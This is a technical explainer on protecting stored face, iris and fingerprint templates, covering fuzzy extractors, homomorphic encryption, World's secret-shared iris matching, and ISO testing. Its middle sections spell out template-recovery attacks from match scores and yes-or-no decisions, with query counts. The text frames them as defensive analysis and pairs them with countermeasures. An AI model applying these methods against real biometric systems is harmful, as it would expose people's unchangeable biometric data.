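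| Protection | Genuine pairs accepted | Strangers accepted | Rebuilt faces matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Facial-FE, 8-dimensional lattice | 92.9% | 11.2% | 99.8% |
| Facial-FE, 24-dimensional lattice | 92.3% | 3.3% | 65.1% |
| The same, with a random grid point | 92.3% | 3.3% | 66.5% |
| Snapper-FE | 83.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |

Choosing the grid point at random, as in ordinary fuzzy commitment, made no difference to PIPE, because rounding the stored offset removes most of the randomness. An earlier inversion attack succeeded in only 0.8% of cases against this randomized version, so a tester who relied on that attack would have thought the scheme safe.

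Prabhakar and colleagues also studied a scheme that uses a new random lattice for each enrolment. A thief gets 120 equations from each record for an embedding of 180 numbers, so two records are enough to solve for it. Using two records made from the same picture, the researchers recovered the embedding exactly for all 1,000 pictures tested. A new photograph at each enrolment would add errors to the equations. Decoding took about a minute per login, but a slow preparation step at enrolment reduced this to 0.6 milliseconds.

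Their own proposal, Snapper-FE, stores no offset. It splits the embedding into 21 blocks, rounds each to a grid point and stores a separate hash of each, along with the public hash keys. A login succeeds if at least four blocks match. PIPE did no better than random guessing against it. The rounding reduces accuracy, because two photographs of one person may fall on different sides of a boundary. A majority vote over several photographs raised the acceptance of genuine users above 92% and cut the FMR below 2%. An FMR of 2% is still 200 times NIST's limit for logins and caps the key strength at 5.6 bits. A more accurate recogniser than FaceNet might do better.

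Prabhakar and colleagues argue that a high FMR is mainly an impersonation risk, since a stranger's face that happens to match need not resemble the victim. Their proof that the stored data hides the face requires enough min-entropy in every block, which they left to later work to measure. Their own error rates show that at least one block has too little. At an FMR of 4%, one pair of strangers in 25 agrees on at least four of the 21 blocks, so strangers agree on at least 0.76% of blocks on average. In at least one block, some value must therefore occur at least 0.76% of the time, which limits that block's min-entropy to about seven bits. The theorem requires at least 30 bits for the 32-bit hashes in the experiment.

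A thief could exploit this by hashing strangers' blocks one at a time and collecting the matches, which might gradually reveal a coarse version of the embedding. The experiments did not test this attack, because PIPE received only the hashes and their keys. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest hashing several blocks together to increase the entropy, which would also make this attack harder. But an error in any one block would then stop the whole group from matching, so the system would reject more genuine users.

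## Comparing templates while they stay encrypted

A thief who has copied a fuzzy extractor's record can try strangers' faces on it offline, because the record shows when a face matches. *Homomorphic encryption* prevents this. It lets a server add encrypted numbers, and in some schemes multiply them, without decrypting them, and the result stays encrypted. A thief who copies the database can still compute comparisons, but cannot read the scores without the secret key.

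### An inner product with an encrypted template

The Paillier scheme can only add. The operator publishes a number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a whole number m, the software picks a random number r and computes

E(m) = (1 + n)ᵐ · rⁿ mod n²

where "mod n²" means the remainder after division by n². Multiplying two ciphertexts adds their exponents, so E(a) · E(b) is an encryption of a + b. With a toy key of n = 15, which anyone could break, 158 is an encryption of 2 and 154 an encryption of 3. Their product, 24,332, leaves a remainder of 32 after division by 225, and 32 decrypts to 5. Raising E(a) to the power c gives an encryption of c × a, so the server can also multiply an encrypted number by one it knows.

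That is enough for an inner product. In the bank example, the woman's reference is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and her probe is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Paillier handles only whole numbers, so the software multiplies everything by 10, and the bank stores E(6), E(8) and E(0). At login the server computes

E(6)⁸ · E(8)⁶ · E(0)⁰ = E(6 × 8 + 8 × 6 + 0 × 0) = E(96)

The holder of the secret key decrypts the result to get 96, then divides by 100 to get a cosine similarity of 0.96. The server has seen the probe but not the reference. Because r is random, two encryptions of the same template look unrelated, so a thief cannot link them.

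Hiding the probe as well requires multiplying two encrypted numbers. *Fully homomorphic encryption* allows any number of additions and multiplications. *A Review of Homomorphic Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Biometrics* (2023) dates the first such scheme to Gentry's work in 2009 and describes the schemes most used since.

| Scheme | Numbers | Operations on encrypted data | Mathematical basis | Believed to resist quantum computers |
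|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paillier | Whole | Addition, and multiplication by a known number | A problem related to factoring n | No |
| BFV | Whole, exact results | Addition and multiplication | Ring learning with errors | Yes |
| CKKS | Real, approximate results | Addition and multiplication | Ring learning with errors | Yes |

In *learning with errors*, the attacker must find a secret list of numbers from many equations, each slightly wrong. Ordinary algebra would solve the equations if they were exact. The errors grow with every operation on a ciphertext, however, and decryption fails once they are too large. Gentry's remedy, *bootstrapping*, reduces the errors but is slow. An inner product needs only one layer of multiplications, so designers can avoid bootstrapping by choosing parameters that tolerate the errors.

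A large quantum computer could factor n and decrypt every Paillier record. This matters before such a computer exists, because a thief can keep stolen ciphertexts for decades and the victims will still have the same faces and irises.

### Searching a database column by column

Encrypting each number in a template separately is very slow. *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Boddeti, 2018) reports that for embeddings of 512 numbers, it takes 48.7 MB per template and 12.8 seconds per comparison. Most of that space is unused, because a BFV or CKKS ciphertext has thousands of slots that can each hold a number. One addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once. Boddeti packed a whole template into one ciphertext, which reduced these figures to 16 KB and 2.5 milliseconds.

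That layout leaves the 512 products in 512 different slots. To add them up, the server has to rotate the ciphertext nine times per comparison, moving every number to another slot each time. Rotations take a lot of computation, and a search of a million people requires nine million of them.

Engelsma, Jain and Boddeti (2020), in *HERS*, avoided rotations by packing the database column by column. Ciphertext C₁ holds the first number of up to 4,096 people's templates, C₂ holds their second numbers, and so on. For a query q of d numbers, the server computes

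encrypted scores = q₁ · C₁ + q₂ · C₂ + … + q_d · C_d

Each person's score ends up in that person's slot. The client also encrypts the query, repeating each qᵢ in every slot. A million people fill 245 blocks of 4,096 slots. A search therefore takes 245 × 512 = 125,440 multiplications instead of a million, and it needs no rotations. In practice this was about 11 times as fast.

The paper's headline result, a search of 100 million records in 500 seconds, was for fingerprints and relied on shortened templates. A network first compressed each template from 192 numbers to 16, and a search of these found the 10,000 best candidates in 370 seconds. Comparing the candidates' full templates took another 130 seconds. This method requires a second encrypted copy of the database, which takes up 9 TB. The client must also tell the server which 10,000 records to compare again, which reveals that those records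 resemble the query.

Faces do not compress as well. In a search among a million other faces, the correct person ranked first 81.4% of the time when each face was represented by 512 numbers, 79.0% with 128 and 67.9% with 64. With 128 numbers, searching 100 million records took 49 minutes on ten processor cores.

### Replacing multiplications with additions

*IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) made the search much faster by converting every entry of an embedding to −1, 0 or 1. The software changes the entries with the largest absolute values to 1 or −1, according to their sign, and sets the rest to 0. If two entries stay nonzero, (0.1, 0.7, −0.7, 0.1) becomes (0, 1, −1, 0).

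Suppose a database holds three people, and each column of the table is one ciphertext.

| Person | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ | C₄ | Score, C₂ − C₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Cleo | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

For the query (0, 1, −1, 0), the server ignores C₁ and C₄ and subtracts C₃ from C₂. This one subtraction gives all three encrypted scores. Dividing the scores by 2, the number of non-zero entries in each template, gives cosines of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, so Ana is the best match.

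The scores are small whole numbers, so one slot can hold several people's scores. If two people's scores are 12 and 40 and neither can exceed 63, the slot can hold 12 + 64 × 40 = 2,572. Dividing by 64 gives 40, with a remainder of 12. This works only for numbers that are never negative, so IDFace stores the positions of the 1s and the −1s in separate ciphertexts. Each slot holds scores for five to eight people.

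Stored templates keep 341 of their 512 entries, and the query keeps 341, 127 or 63. Keeping fewer entries reduces the number of additions but makes the comparison coarser. The table gives times for a database of about a million people. Kim and colleagues ran all the methods on the same eight-core desktop processor. One of these, MFBR-ID, is a rival method that replaces multiplications with look-up tables.

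| Method | One search | Storage | Enrolling everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.063 s | 2 GB | – |
| HERS, 512 numbers | 48.9 s | 16.5 GB | 199 s |
| HERS, 128 numbers | 12.3 s | 4.1 GB | 49 s |
| MFBR-ID | 0.545 s | 132 GB | 1,641 s |
| IDFace with Paillier, 63 entries | 7.08 s | 1.5 GB | 501 s |
| IDFace with CKKS, 341 entries | 0.753 s | 6.6 GB | 109 s |
| IDFace with CKKS, 127 entries | 0.232 s | 4.7 GB | 80 s |
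| IDFace with CKKS, 63 entries | 0.126 s | 4.1 GB | 72 s |

At its fastest, IDFace takes only twice as long as an unprotected search. However, this requires giving the server the unencrypted query, which determines which ciphertexts the server adds. HERS normally encrypts the query, but the researchers turned off that encryption to make the comparison with IDFace fair.

They report that accuracy falls by less than 1% on standard benchmarks. This holds for one-to-one comparison, where the fastest setting lost at most 0.8 percentage points, but not quite for searches. On IJB-C, a harder set of photographs, the unprotected system found 96.4% of enrolled people at a false positive identification rate of 1 in 100, and the fastest setting found 95.2%. The two slower settings lost 0.5 and 0.7 points. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the results ranged from 2.2 points below the unprotected system to 2.8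 above it, which suggests that the test is too noisy at that rate to measure a small loss.

Systems that also hide the query remain far slower. In *BioZKFHE* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the client encrypts the query, and the server must prove that it computed the scores correctly. A search took about 22 seconds with 10,000 templates and 44 seconds with 40,000. If the time kept growing at that rate, a search of a million templates would take about 12 minutes.

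### Splitting templates between organisations

With homomorphic encryption, anyone who obtains the secret key can decrypt every template in the database. *Secure multi-party computation* can work without such a key. The software splits each template into random-looking *shares* and gives them to different organisations, which compute a result together without any of them seeing the template.

In Shamir's scheme, each share is a point on a random line whose value at z = 0 is the secret. The example below splits the secrets 3 and 2 among three parties, who hold the points at z = 1, 2 and 3. All values are remainders after division by 11.

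| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 3, from the line 3 + 4z | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Shares of 2, from the line 2 + 5z | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Product of the party's two shares | 5 | 0 | 2 |

One share reveals nothing, because a line through that point exists for every possible secret. Two shares determine the line and reveal the secret. To multiply the two secrets, the parties multiply their products by the fixed weights 3, −3 and 1 and add the results. This gives 3 × 5 − 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 17, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11, and 6 is the product of the secrets, 3 × 2.

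To compute an inner product, each party multiplies its own pairs of shares and adds up the results before sending anything. Comparing two templates of 12,800 numbers therefore takes no more communication than multiplying two numbers.

### World's iris check

World, formerly Worldcoin, a project that issues one digital identity per person, runs the largest known deployment. Its scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's irises, and World then checks that nobody with the same irises has already enrolled. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes the protocol, which uses three parties and Shamir shares.

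The iris codes have 12,800 bits, and each code has a mask marking its unusable bits. The software writes a usable 0 as 1, a usable 1 as −1 and an unusable bit as 0. The inner product of two codes is the number of usable bits that agree minus the number that differ. If 8 of 10 usable bits agree, the inner product is 6, and the share of usable bits that differ is (10 − 6) / 20, or 20%. This method cut the data exchanged in a search of a million codes from about 3 GB to 2 MB.

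The parties must still check each result against the threshold without revealing the result. This check takes many rounds of messages and accounted for about 80% of the running time. The last step combines the answers into one bit that shows whether anybody matched, but not who.

Each party used eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors, with network links of up to 3.2 terabits per second. The system tries each eye in 31 rotations to allow for tilted heads, so one new person requires 62 comparisons with every stored code. Checking 32 people against 4.2 million codes took 1.94 seconds, a rate of 4.29 billion comparisons per second.

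The protocol is also fast on ordinary hardware, making 690,000 comparisons a second on a single processor core. The homomorphic version of Janus, a system for detecting duplicate registrations for humanitarian aid, made 400 a second, even though its codes were much shorter. Another version of Janus decrypts templates inside a protected processor. It checked 8,000 people in 50 milliseconds, while the homomorphic version took 40 seconds, but researchers regularly find ways to extract data from such processors. World also considered encryption. *Biometric security at any scale*, by its contractor Inversed Tech, describes an early prototype that the company built using fully homomorphic encryption.

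World has changed the set-up more than once. The first version ran on two nodes, according to Least Authority's audit *Worldcoin MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check*. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin open-sources revamped biometric data system* reports that the switch to secret shares let the Worldcoin Foundation delete its earlier iris code system. Least Authority's later audit, *World* (2024), covers the move to three nodes and a new sharing scheme.

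Four outside organisations run the version that World launched in 2025: the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley. Neither the foundation nor Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, runs a node, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. The new version also hides the masks. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) reports that the new version no longer exposes the Hamming distances (the counts of differing bits).

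World gives its speed as 50 million "pairwise uniqueness comparisons" a second, which may not be in the same units as the earlier figure of 4.29 billion. If World counts pairs of people, at 62 code comparisons per pair, its speed is 3.1 billion code comparisons a second.

In March 2026 the system was serving nearly 18 million people, according to The Next Web's *Austrian startup TACEO launches a network that runs sensitive computation* (2026). By October World was offering to put Orbs in offices so that employees could prove on Zoom calls that they were human, according to Torpey's *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026). The article also lists the orders against the project, which were based on objections that secret sharing does not address. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner stopped its scanning in 2024 because it collected more data than necessary. In 2025 a Kenyan court ordered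 it to delete the data it had collected there, and the Philippine regulator told it to stop, both because cryptocurrency payments had undermined people's consent.

### Who can decrypt, collude or cheat

Most of these designs assume that the parties are *semi-honest*, meaning that they follow the protocol but may study everything they see. The table shows what happens when that assumption fails or the parties are no longer separate.

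| System | Who sees the new sample | Who can recover stored templates | What one dishonest server can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERS | The client | The client's key holder, with the database | Return false scores |
| IDFace | The database server | The key server, with the database | Read every query; submit false scores for decryption |
| BioZKFHE | The client | A set number of committee members, with the database | Refuse to answer; the committee should reject false scores |
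| World, three-party protocol | The Orb | Any two of the three parties | Falsify the answer |

IDFace uses separate database and key servers, which protects people if a thief copies the database server's disks. This separation gives no protection if one administrator controls both servers. The key server should therefore be tamper-resistant hardware, an option Kim and colleagues suggest, or belong to a separate organisation.

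An intruder who stays on the database server is more dangerous than one who copies its data and leaves. An intruder who stays sees every new query and can replace the encrypted scores sent to the key server with other ciphertexts, such as pieces of a stored template, which the key server can't distinguish from scores. The key server returns only the best match above the threshold, but *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) argues that even accept-or-reject answers can reveal a template.

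Encryption also does not show that a score is correct. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a zero, so a dishonest server could hide a duplicate registration by returning zeros for everybody. To prevent this, BioZKFHE has the server attach a proof to each batch of encrypted scores, and a committee checks the proofs before decrypting anything. Each member holds a share of the decryption key, and a set number of members must cooperate to use it.

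Xin and colleagues have since corrected one part of the published design. The data needed to check the proofs must stay secret from the server, because a server that had it could forge proofs. The committee therefore checks the proofs, and a blockchain only records the outcome. Outsiders cannot verify the scores, so both secrecy and correctness can fail if enough committee members collude.

World's protocol gives no such proof. Bloemen and colleagues say they could adapt it to catch dishonest parties and have run preliminary experiments. They tested the protocol on Amazon's cloud and expected a real deployment to keep the parties' machines in one data centre for speed. Whoever controls that data centre might be able to reach all the shares, even if the parties are formally independent. An operator should ask who administers each party's machines, which cloud they run in and which country's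 law applies.

Renewal also depends on keeping the key secret. *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* proposes revoking stolen templates by issuing new keys. This works as long as the thief has only ciphertexts. A thief who also has the old key can decrypt the template, and re-encrypting the same face does not make the template secret again. Parties that hold shares can regularly replace them with new random ones, so that a share stolen from one party before a replacement cannot be combined with one stolen from another party afterward.

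### The face before encryption

In all four systems, the software computes the template from an unencrypted image of the face, finger or eye, and encryption or secret sharing starts afterwards. Running the recognition network on an encrypted image would take far more computation than an inner product, because it involves many layers of multiplications separated by steps that are neither additions nor multiplications. Malware on the capture device can copy the image however well the database is protected. World's users also keep a signed copy of the Orb's picture of their face on their phones, and that copy needs its own protection.

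The server cannot inspect the encrypted data it receives, so any test for a mask or an injected video has to happen before encryption, on a device the operator trusts. The server also cannot check the length of the embedding, and a longer embedding can raise the score. The stranger in the bank example scores 0.48 against the woman's reference, below the threshold of 0.7. If the stranger controls the app and doubles every number in the probe before encrypting it, the score becomes 0.96. BioZKFHE assumes that the client prepares its data correctly. A bank whose customers use their own phones cannot assume this, so it needs a proof that the encrypted embedding has length 1, or trusted hardware that computes and encrypts the embedding.

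## Limiting what match results reveal

Encryption can hide a template from every server that handles it, but somebody still has to learn whether the probe matched. Each match result reveals a little about the stored template, so an attacker who can keep submitting probes may learn enough to work out the template without breaking the encryption or stealing the database.

### Hill climbing

The oldest method, *hill climbing*, works on systems that return similarity scores. The attacker submits a random embedding, changes it slightly and submits it again. The attacker keeps the change if the score rises and undoes it otherwise. *Security in biometric systems* (2020) describes this as an ordinary search for the maximum of a function, in this case the comparison algorithm.

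Hill climbing is slow for long templates. For a template of 512 numbers, the cosine between a random change and the direction to the target is typically only 1/√512, or about 0.04, so little of each change moves the guess toward the target. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman tried the method on an encrypted system that returned squared distances. After 4,000 attempts, the squared distance to the stored template was still about 0.33 on average. That is close enough to log in, since the system's limits ranged from 0.97 to 1.44, but it does not recover the exact template.

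### Solving for the template

An attacker can do much better by treating each score as an equation. For a stored template f and a submitted embedding q, both of length 1, the cosine score is

c = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + f_d q_d

The attacker knows q and c, so this is a linear equation in the d unknown numbers of f. In the bank example, submitting (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would return 0.6, 0.8 and 0, which are the three numbers of the woman's reference. Ordinary face embeddings work too, provided none is a weighted sum of the others. A template of 512 numbers therefore takes 512 queries, and the attacker can choose them all in advance.

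A squared Euclidean distance also contains the squares of the unknown numbers, but their sum is the same in every equation. Subtracting one equation from all the others removes that sum, so 513 queries are enough. In experiments by Rahimi and colleagues, every template recovered this way was close enough to the original to pass.

This is a serious problem for encrypted searches that give the client all the scores. In HERS, the client decrypts a score for every enrolled person, so a dishonest client could recover every template in the database from the same 512 searches. These searches would take about seven hours on a database of a million people, at the 48.9 seconds per search reported earlier.

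An attacker who only wants to be accepted as the victim needs fewer scores. *Template recovery attack on encrypted face recognition systems with unprotected decision* (2025) used computer-generated faces as queries and looked for a template of length 1 that fitted the scores. The median number of scores needed to match another photograph of the victim was 50 at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, 55 to 60 at 1 in 10,000, and 130 to 192 at 1 in 100,000. Fifty was the smallest number tried, so fewer may be enough at an FMR of 1 in 1,000.

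The same study describes a version of the attack that a limit on attempts does not prevent, because it needs only one ordinary search by the victim. A service provider who sees the scores enrols a set of generated faces in the database. When a real person's probe arrives for a search, the provider receives its scores against all the planted faces and can recover the probe from those scores.

In October 2026, Rahimi and colleagues reported in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* that about 50 scores were enough to recover a template almost exactly. Their queries followed the directions in which face embeddings vary most. Fifty linear equations cannot determine 512 independent numbers, so the result implies that the templates in this test varied almost entirely in about 50 directions. Templates from other recognisers may vary in more directions. On the recogniser used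 in the study with generated faces, 50 scores were usually too few even to pass at an FMR of 1 in 100,000.

### Recovery from yes-or-no answers

Newer encrypted systems return only the decision, which deprives the attacker of these equations. Rahimi and colleagues found a way to rebuild them. If the system uses Euclidean distance, it accepts every embedding within some distance T of the template f. The accepted embeddings fill a sphere with f at its centre, and the attacker finds the centre as follows:

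1. Submit different faces until the system accepts one, whose embedding is c. This takes 1/FMR attempts on average.
2. Move a distance of 2T from c in a random direction, which leads out of the sphere because c is less than T from the centre.
3. Submit the midpoint between the accepted point and the rejected one. If the system accepts it, it replaces the accepted point, and otherwise it replaces the rejected one. Each answer halves the gap, so after P answers the attacker knows a point on the edge to within T/2ᴾ.
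4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are d + 1 edge points, then solve for the centre.

Every edge point q satisfies ‖q − f‖² = T². Subtracting the equation for one edge point from the equation for another cancels both T² and ‖f‖²:

2f · (q₁ − q₂) = ‖q₁‖² − ‖q₂‖²

This is linear in f. In two dimensions, suppose the edge points are (6, 2), (1, 7) and (4, 6), and the centre is (x, y). The first two points give x − y = −1, and the last two give 3x − y = 1. The centre is therefore (1, 2), which is 5 away from all three points.

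The expected number of attempts is

1/FMR + P(d + 1)

With an FMR of 0.1%, P = 20 and d = 512, the total is 1,000 + 20 × 513 = 11,260. It rises to 20,260 at NIST's FMR limit of 1 in 10,000, and to more than a million at an FMR of 1 in a million. An attacker with a good photograph of the victim can skip the search for an accepted face, but gains less from the template because they already know the victim's face.

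With cosine similarity, the accepted embeddings form a cone around f. The attacker rotates c instead of moving it in a straight line, and rescales every midpoint to length 1. Each edge point q satisfies f · q = τ, where τ is the threshold. This equation is already linear, so d edge points are enough, and the number of attempts falls slightly to 1/FMR + Pd, or 11,240.

Rahimi and colleagues describe their attack as the first to reconstruct templates from decisions alone, which is true at most for embeddings of real numbers. Pagnin, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, in *On the Leakage of Information in Biometric Authentication*, had already proved that a *centre search* works on templates made of bits or whole numbers. For an iris code, the attacker starts from an accepted code and flips bits until the system only just rejects it. If the attacker then flips one more bit, the system accepts the code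 only if that bit was wrong, so testing each bit this way reveals the whole code with one query per bit.

In *Exploit the Leak*, Durbet, Thiry-Atighehchi and colleagues (2023) give an upper bound of n + 2ε queries for this search, where n is the number of bits and ε is the number of errors tolerated. For a 2,048-bit iris code with a tolerance of 655 bits (32%), the bound is 3,358 queries. They also give an exponential worst case for finding the first accepted code, but this assumes that the attacker has to try arbitrary bit strings. An attacker with a collection of real iris codes needs about 1/FMR attempts.

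An attacker needs far fewer queries to recover a template if the matcher reveals more than whether the sample matched. If it reveals which bits differ, one query is enough to recover an entire binary template. Durbet and colleagues point out that malware or a side channel, such as the time a comparison takes, can leak such details even if the system itself returns only a decision.

### How well the attacks worked

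Rahimi and colleagues tested the attack on decisions using ArcFace and FaceNet, with 300 targets from each of two photograph collections, LFW and CelebA. They used both distance measures at FMRs of 1% and 0.1%, and counted a template as recovered if the error was below 1% of the system's threshold. The attack recovered 97.6% to 100% of templates, depending on the combination. Averaging the embeddings of all the strangers the system accepted recovered at most 4.0%.

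A diffusion model reduced the number of attempts to about 2,000. The model generates a face whose embedding fits the edge points found so far. Because it produces only plausible faces, fewer than 100 edge points are enough. This version needs gradients from the recogniser, so the attacker must know the recogniser's parameters, which isn't necessary in the version that only solves equations.

In the 2025 paper, the researchers also used a face generator to turn templates recovered from decisions into pictures. At an FMR of 0.1%, the system that had held the template accepted 99% of the pictures for ArcFace and 100% for FaceNet. The paper's headline figure of over 98% refers to this test, the easiest one. When the researchers compared the pictures with a different photograph on the other recogniser, the rates fell to 55% and 33.6%.

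The table compares the attacks on face templates.

| Attack | Answers needed | What the attacker submits | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | Scores | Embeddings | 4,000 | Close enough to pass |
| Linear equations | Scores | Embeddings | 512–513 | Nearly exact template |
| Generated faces | Scores | Faces with known embeddings | 50–192 (median) | Close enough to pass |
| Edge search | Decisions | Embeddings | About 11,000 | Nearly exact template |
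| Edge search with diffusion model | Decisions | Embeddings | About 2,000 | Nearly exact template |

The tests with decisions did not use the encrypted comparison. A correct encrypted system would give the same answers more slowly.

### Does the attacker need to submit embeddings?

The edge search assumes that the attacker can send the comparison module any list of numbers. To do that, the attacker must control the sensor, the app or the connection behind them, because someone standing in front of a genuine camera can submit only faces.

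This restriction does little to protect a system that reveals scores, because an attacker who can run the same recogniser can calculate the embeddings of the submitted faces. Even without knowing the embeddings, an attacker can search for a matching picture. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) did this with about 40,000 queries per face, and acknowledges that coarse scores or limits on the query rate could make the attack impractical.

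The edge search would be affected much more, because its later steps submit embeddings that differ by less than a thousandth of T, far less than the difference between two photographs of the same person. An attacker could try to generate a picture for each midpoint, but errors in the pictures would soon exceed the remaining gap. None of these studies tested how much of the template such an attacker could still recover.

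### Attempt limits

NIST allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has adequate presentation attack detection. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and it must disable biometric login after 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with such detection.

These limits are too loose for a system that leaks scores. An attacker could make 100 attempts in about 45 minutes, and the median attack with generated faces needed only 55 to 60 scores at NIST's FMR. The attacker could also send the queries in small batches and wait for the counter to reset.

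When a system returns only decisions, attempt limits make it hard to find the first accepted face. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, trying 100 ordinary faces on each account would succeed on only about ten accounts in every thousand. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) compares spreading guesses over many accounts to password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on each, and notes that identification systems often have no attempt limit.

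Once the attacker has an accepted embedding, a limit on consecutive failures no longer works. NIST recommends resetting the count after a successful login, so the attacker can resubmit the accepted embedding after every fourth failure. This increases the number of queries in the edge search by at most a quarter.

The operator needs a second counter that counts successful attempts too and does not reset after them. With a cap of 20 attempts a day on each account, the edge search's 10,260 queries would take about 17 months. Even the version with the diffusion model would take about 100 days. The cap only slows the attack, so an account that reaches it day after day should trigger an investigation. NIST's requirement for a physical authenticator also helps if the system checks the phone or security key before it compares the biometric.

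### Withholding or blurring the answers

Hiding scores is the most clearly worthwhile of these measures. The attacker then needs thousands of queries instead of dozens or hundreds, and has to find an accepted face first. The operator has to remove the scores from error messages, logs and interfaces for business customers as well as from the login screen. An encrypted system should also compare the scores with the threshold under encryption or inside protected hardware, but many designs decrypt the scores first because that is faster.

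Rounding the scores is a weak substitute. In the study with generated faces, 512 exact scores were enough to produce a passing template every time at an FMR of 1 in 100,000. Two methods of rounding lowered the success rate to 75–77%, but it rose to 91–92% with 4,000 scores. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) also concluded that rounding could not stop its score-guided search.

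Rahimi and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the decisions or the threshold, but did not test this. A system that reversed 10% of its decisions at random would accept one stranger in ten, so only a little noise is tolerable. An attacker can average out a little noise by repeating each query, or by altering each repeat slightly if the system always gives the same answer to the same query.

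### Proving that a camera captured the probe

A system that accepts only genuine captures blocks the edge search, because the search submits chosen midpoints, which no camera produces. When comparison is done centrally, NIST requires the system to authenticate the sensor or the device containing it, and to use an authenticated, protected channel. These measures keep out unknown devices, but they do not help if malware on a genuine phone can replace the embedding after capture and before the phone authenticates the message.

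*BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) moves the signature closer to the camera. For each login, the system issues a new random challenge. A certified capture module takes the picture, computes the embedding and produces a *commitment*, a sealed value that fixes the embedding without revealing it. The module then deducts one attempt from its budget and signs the commitment together with the challenge. The user's phone supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the committed probe is close enough to the enrolled template without revealing the underlying data.

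Without the signature, a dishonest phone could commit to the enrolled template and prove a distance of zero. Wang and colleagues carried out this attack on a version that signed commitments supplied by the phone. With the full design, preparing the proof took a median of 1.99 seconds, compared with 1.12 seconds when the capture device was trusted to do the matching.

BioBind protects the login better than it protects the template. The phone needs both the probe and the enrolled template to compute the proof, so malware on the phone can read them without sending any queries. The design also depends on the certified devices keeping their signing keys secret and the enrolment station deleting its copy of the template. The capture module still needs presentation attack detection.

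### Detecting a search for the edge

An edge search should look very different from ordinary logins because most of its queries fall extremely close to the threshold, and successive queries can be almost identical. An operator could flag accounts with many queries of either kind. Checking that every probe has length 1 would catch the Euclidean version but not the cosine version, whose probes all have length 1.

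An attacker who knows about the detector could work on many directions in turn, so that successive queries no longer resemble each other, and spread the queries over weeks, but the scores would still cluster around the threshold. Rahimi and colleagues list query detection as a possible defence but did not test their attack against it.

Encryption makes attacks harder to detect, because the server can count the attempts but cannot read the probes or the scores. The checks therefore have to run either inside the encrypted computation, which takes more time, or in protected hardware that can read the scores and raise an alarm without releasing them.

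## Choosing a protection and testing the whole system

An operator runs the recogniser and the template protection as one system and has to test them together. ISO/IEC 24745 (second edition, 2022) defines irreversibility, unlinkability and renewability, and ISO/IEC 30136, *Performance testing of biometric template protection schemes* (2018), covers how to measure them. The 2018 edition was still the published one in mid-2026. *Evaluation and testing of biometric template protection schemes* (2026) is the draft of its second edition, on which DIN, the German standards body, took comments until 20 August 2026.

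The tester first decides what the attacker knows. In ISO/IEC 30136, the general attacker knows the whole protection scheme. *ISO/IEC 30136 Performance Testing of Template Protection Schemes* (Gomez-Barrero, 2025) divides this attacker into three levels. At the *standard* level, the keys stay secret. An *advanced* attacker can also submit chosen inputs, and under *full disclosure* the attacker also has the keys. A buyer should ask for results with the keys secret and with the keys disclosed. The 2018 standard does not cover tests of traditional encryption, so an encrypted system also needs a cryptographer to check its parameters and key storage.

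### Accuracy with and without protection

The tester runs the same samples through the recogniser with and without protection and compares the false non-match rates (FNMR) at the false match rate (FMR) the operator will use. ISO/IEC 30136 calls the difference *accuracy degradation*. If each user has a separate key, the tester also runs the stolen-key test.

Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues (2025) show why this test matters in *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*. They tried PolyProtect, the polynomial transformation described earlier, on the faces of 942 people in Ethiopia and the fingerprints of 119 people in Ghana. The fingerprint recogniser had an equal error rate of 40.2%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. PolyProtect appeared to reduce this to between 6% and 7%, which the researchers thought could be valuable in the field. But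 when impostors had the victim's key, the rate went back to about 40%, so nearly all the improvement had come from the keys.

The face results were much better. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and an overlap of 4, the FNMR was 5.7% without protection, 4.4% with separate keys and 8.1% with stolen keys. The rise from 5.7% to 8.1% is the fair estimate of the accuracy lost to protection.

### Irreversibility, before and after the keys leak

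ISO/IEC 30136 distinguishes two kinds of harm. In a *privacy compromise*, the attacker discovers part of the original biometric data. In a *secrecy compromise*, the attacker is accepted as the victim, perhaps without learning what the victim's biometric looks like. Being accepted with the forged inputs for index-of-maximum hashing is a secrecy compromise. A test report needs a separate figure for each kind of compromise.

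With the keys secret, the tester gives the attacker the algorithm, the stolen records and a large collection of other people's samples. The tester then hands over the keys and repeats the attack, and finally adds several records of each person. The usual result is the *inversion success rate*:

inversion success rate = share of templates for which the attack finds a solution × share of solutions that match the original

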